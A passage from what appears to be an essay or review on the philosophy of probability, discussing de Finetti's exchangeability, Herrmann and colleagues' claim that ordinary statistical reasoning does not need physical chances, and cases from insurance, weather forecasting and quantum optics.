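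Readers of the essay pointed out that the theorem doesn't hold exactly for a finite series. If two counters are drawn without replacement from a bag of two red and two white ones, the probability that both are red is 1/6. The draws are exchangeable, since red then white is as probable as white then red. But no unknown fixed chance could produce this result, because when the overall probability of red on each draw is 1/2, uncertainty about a fixed chance can only raise the probability of two reds above 1/4. Herrmann replied that the difference becomes small when the series is very long.

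On this approach, people still have to decide which cases belong together. An insurer who treats all men of forty as exchangeable will arrive at a figure near 1%. If he thinks smoking matters, he will stop treating them all as exchangeable and reach different figures for smokers and non-smokers. None of these figures has to be a man's true chance. But someone could also treat throws of a fair die and a loaded die as exchangeable. De Finetti can say that her predictions will be worse than those of someone who separates the two, but the natural explanation, as with Vervoort's mixed series, is a physical difference between the dice.

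Herrmann and colleagues claim only that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need chances. They lean towards thinking that chances don't exist, but they accept one reader's objection that this doesn't follow from people being able to reason without them. In *Chance and Necessity*, Spohn tries to combine the two approaches. He starts from Lewis's theory and reinterprets de Finetti's, so that chance is something people project onto the world. He thinks deterministic laws should be treated the same way.

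In practice, people often leave the choice of similar cases to a model. Herrmann and colleagues regard a weather app's 70% chance of rain as a prediction that is based on similar conditions and revised as new data arrive. Likewise, a machine-learning researcher who assumes that data points are independent and have the same distribution may only be judging that their order doesn't matter. Two models can then give different chances of rain for the same afternoon without either being wrong about a physical quantity, and we can compare them by their track records, as Dawid does with forecasters.

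This is harder to accept for photons at a half-silvered sheet of glass. Forecasters can hope to improve on 70% by collecting more data about the weather, but nobody has found any information about a photon that improves on 0.5. Herrmann and colleagues leave the quantum case open. They note that some versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic, while in others, such as GRW theory, quantum states collapse at random and chance is fundamental.
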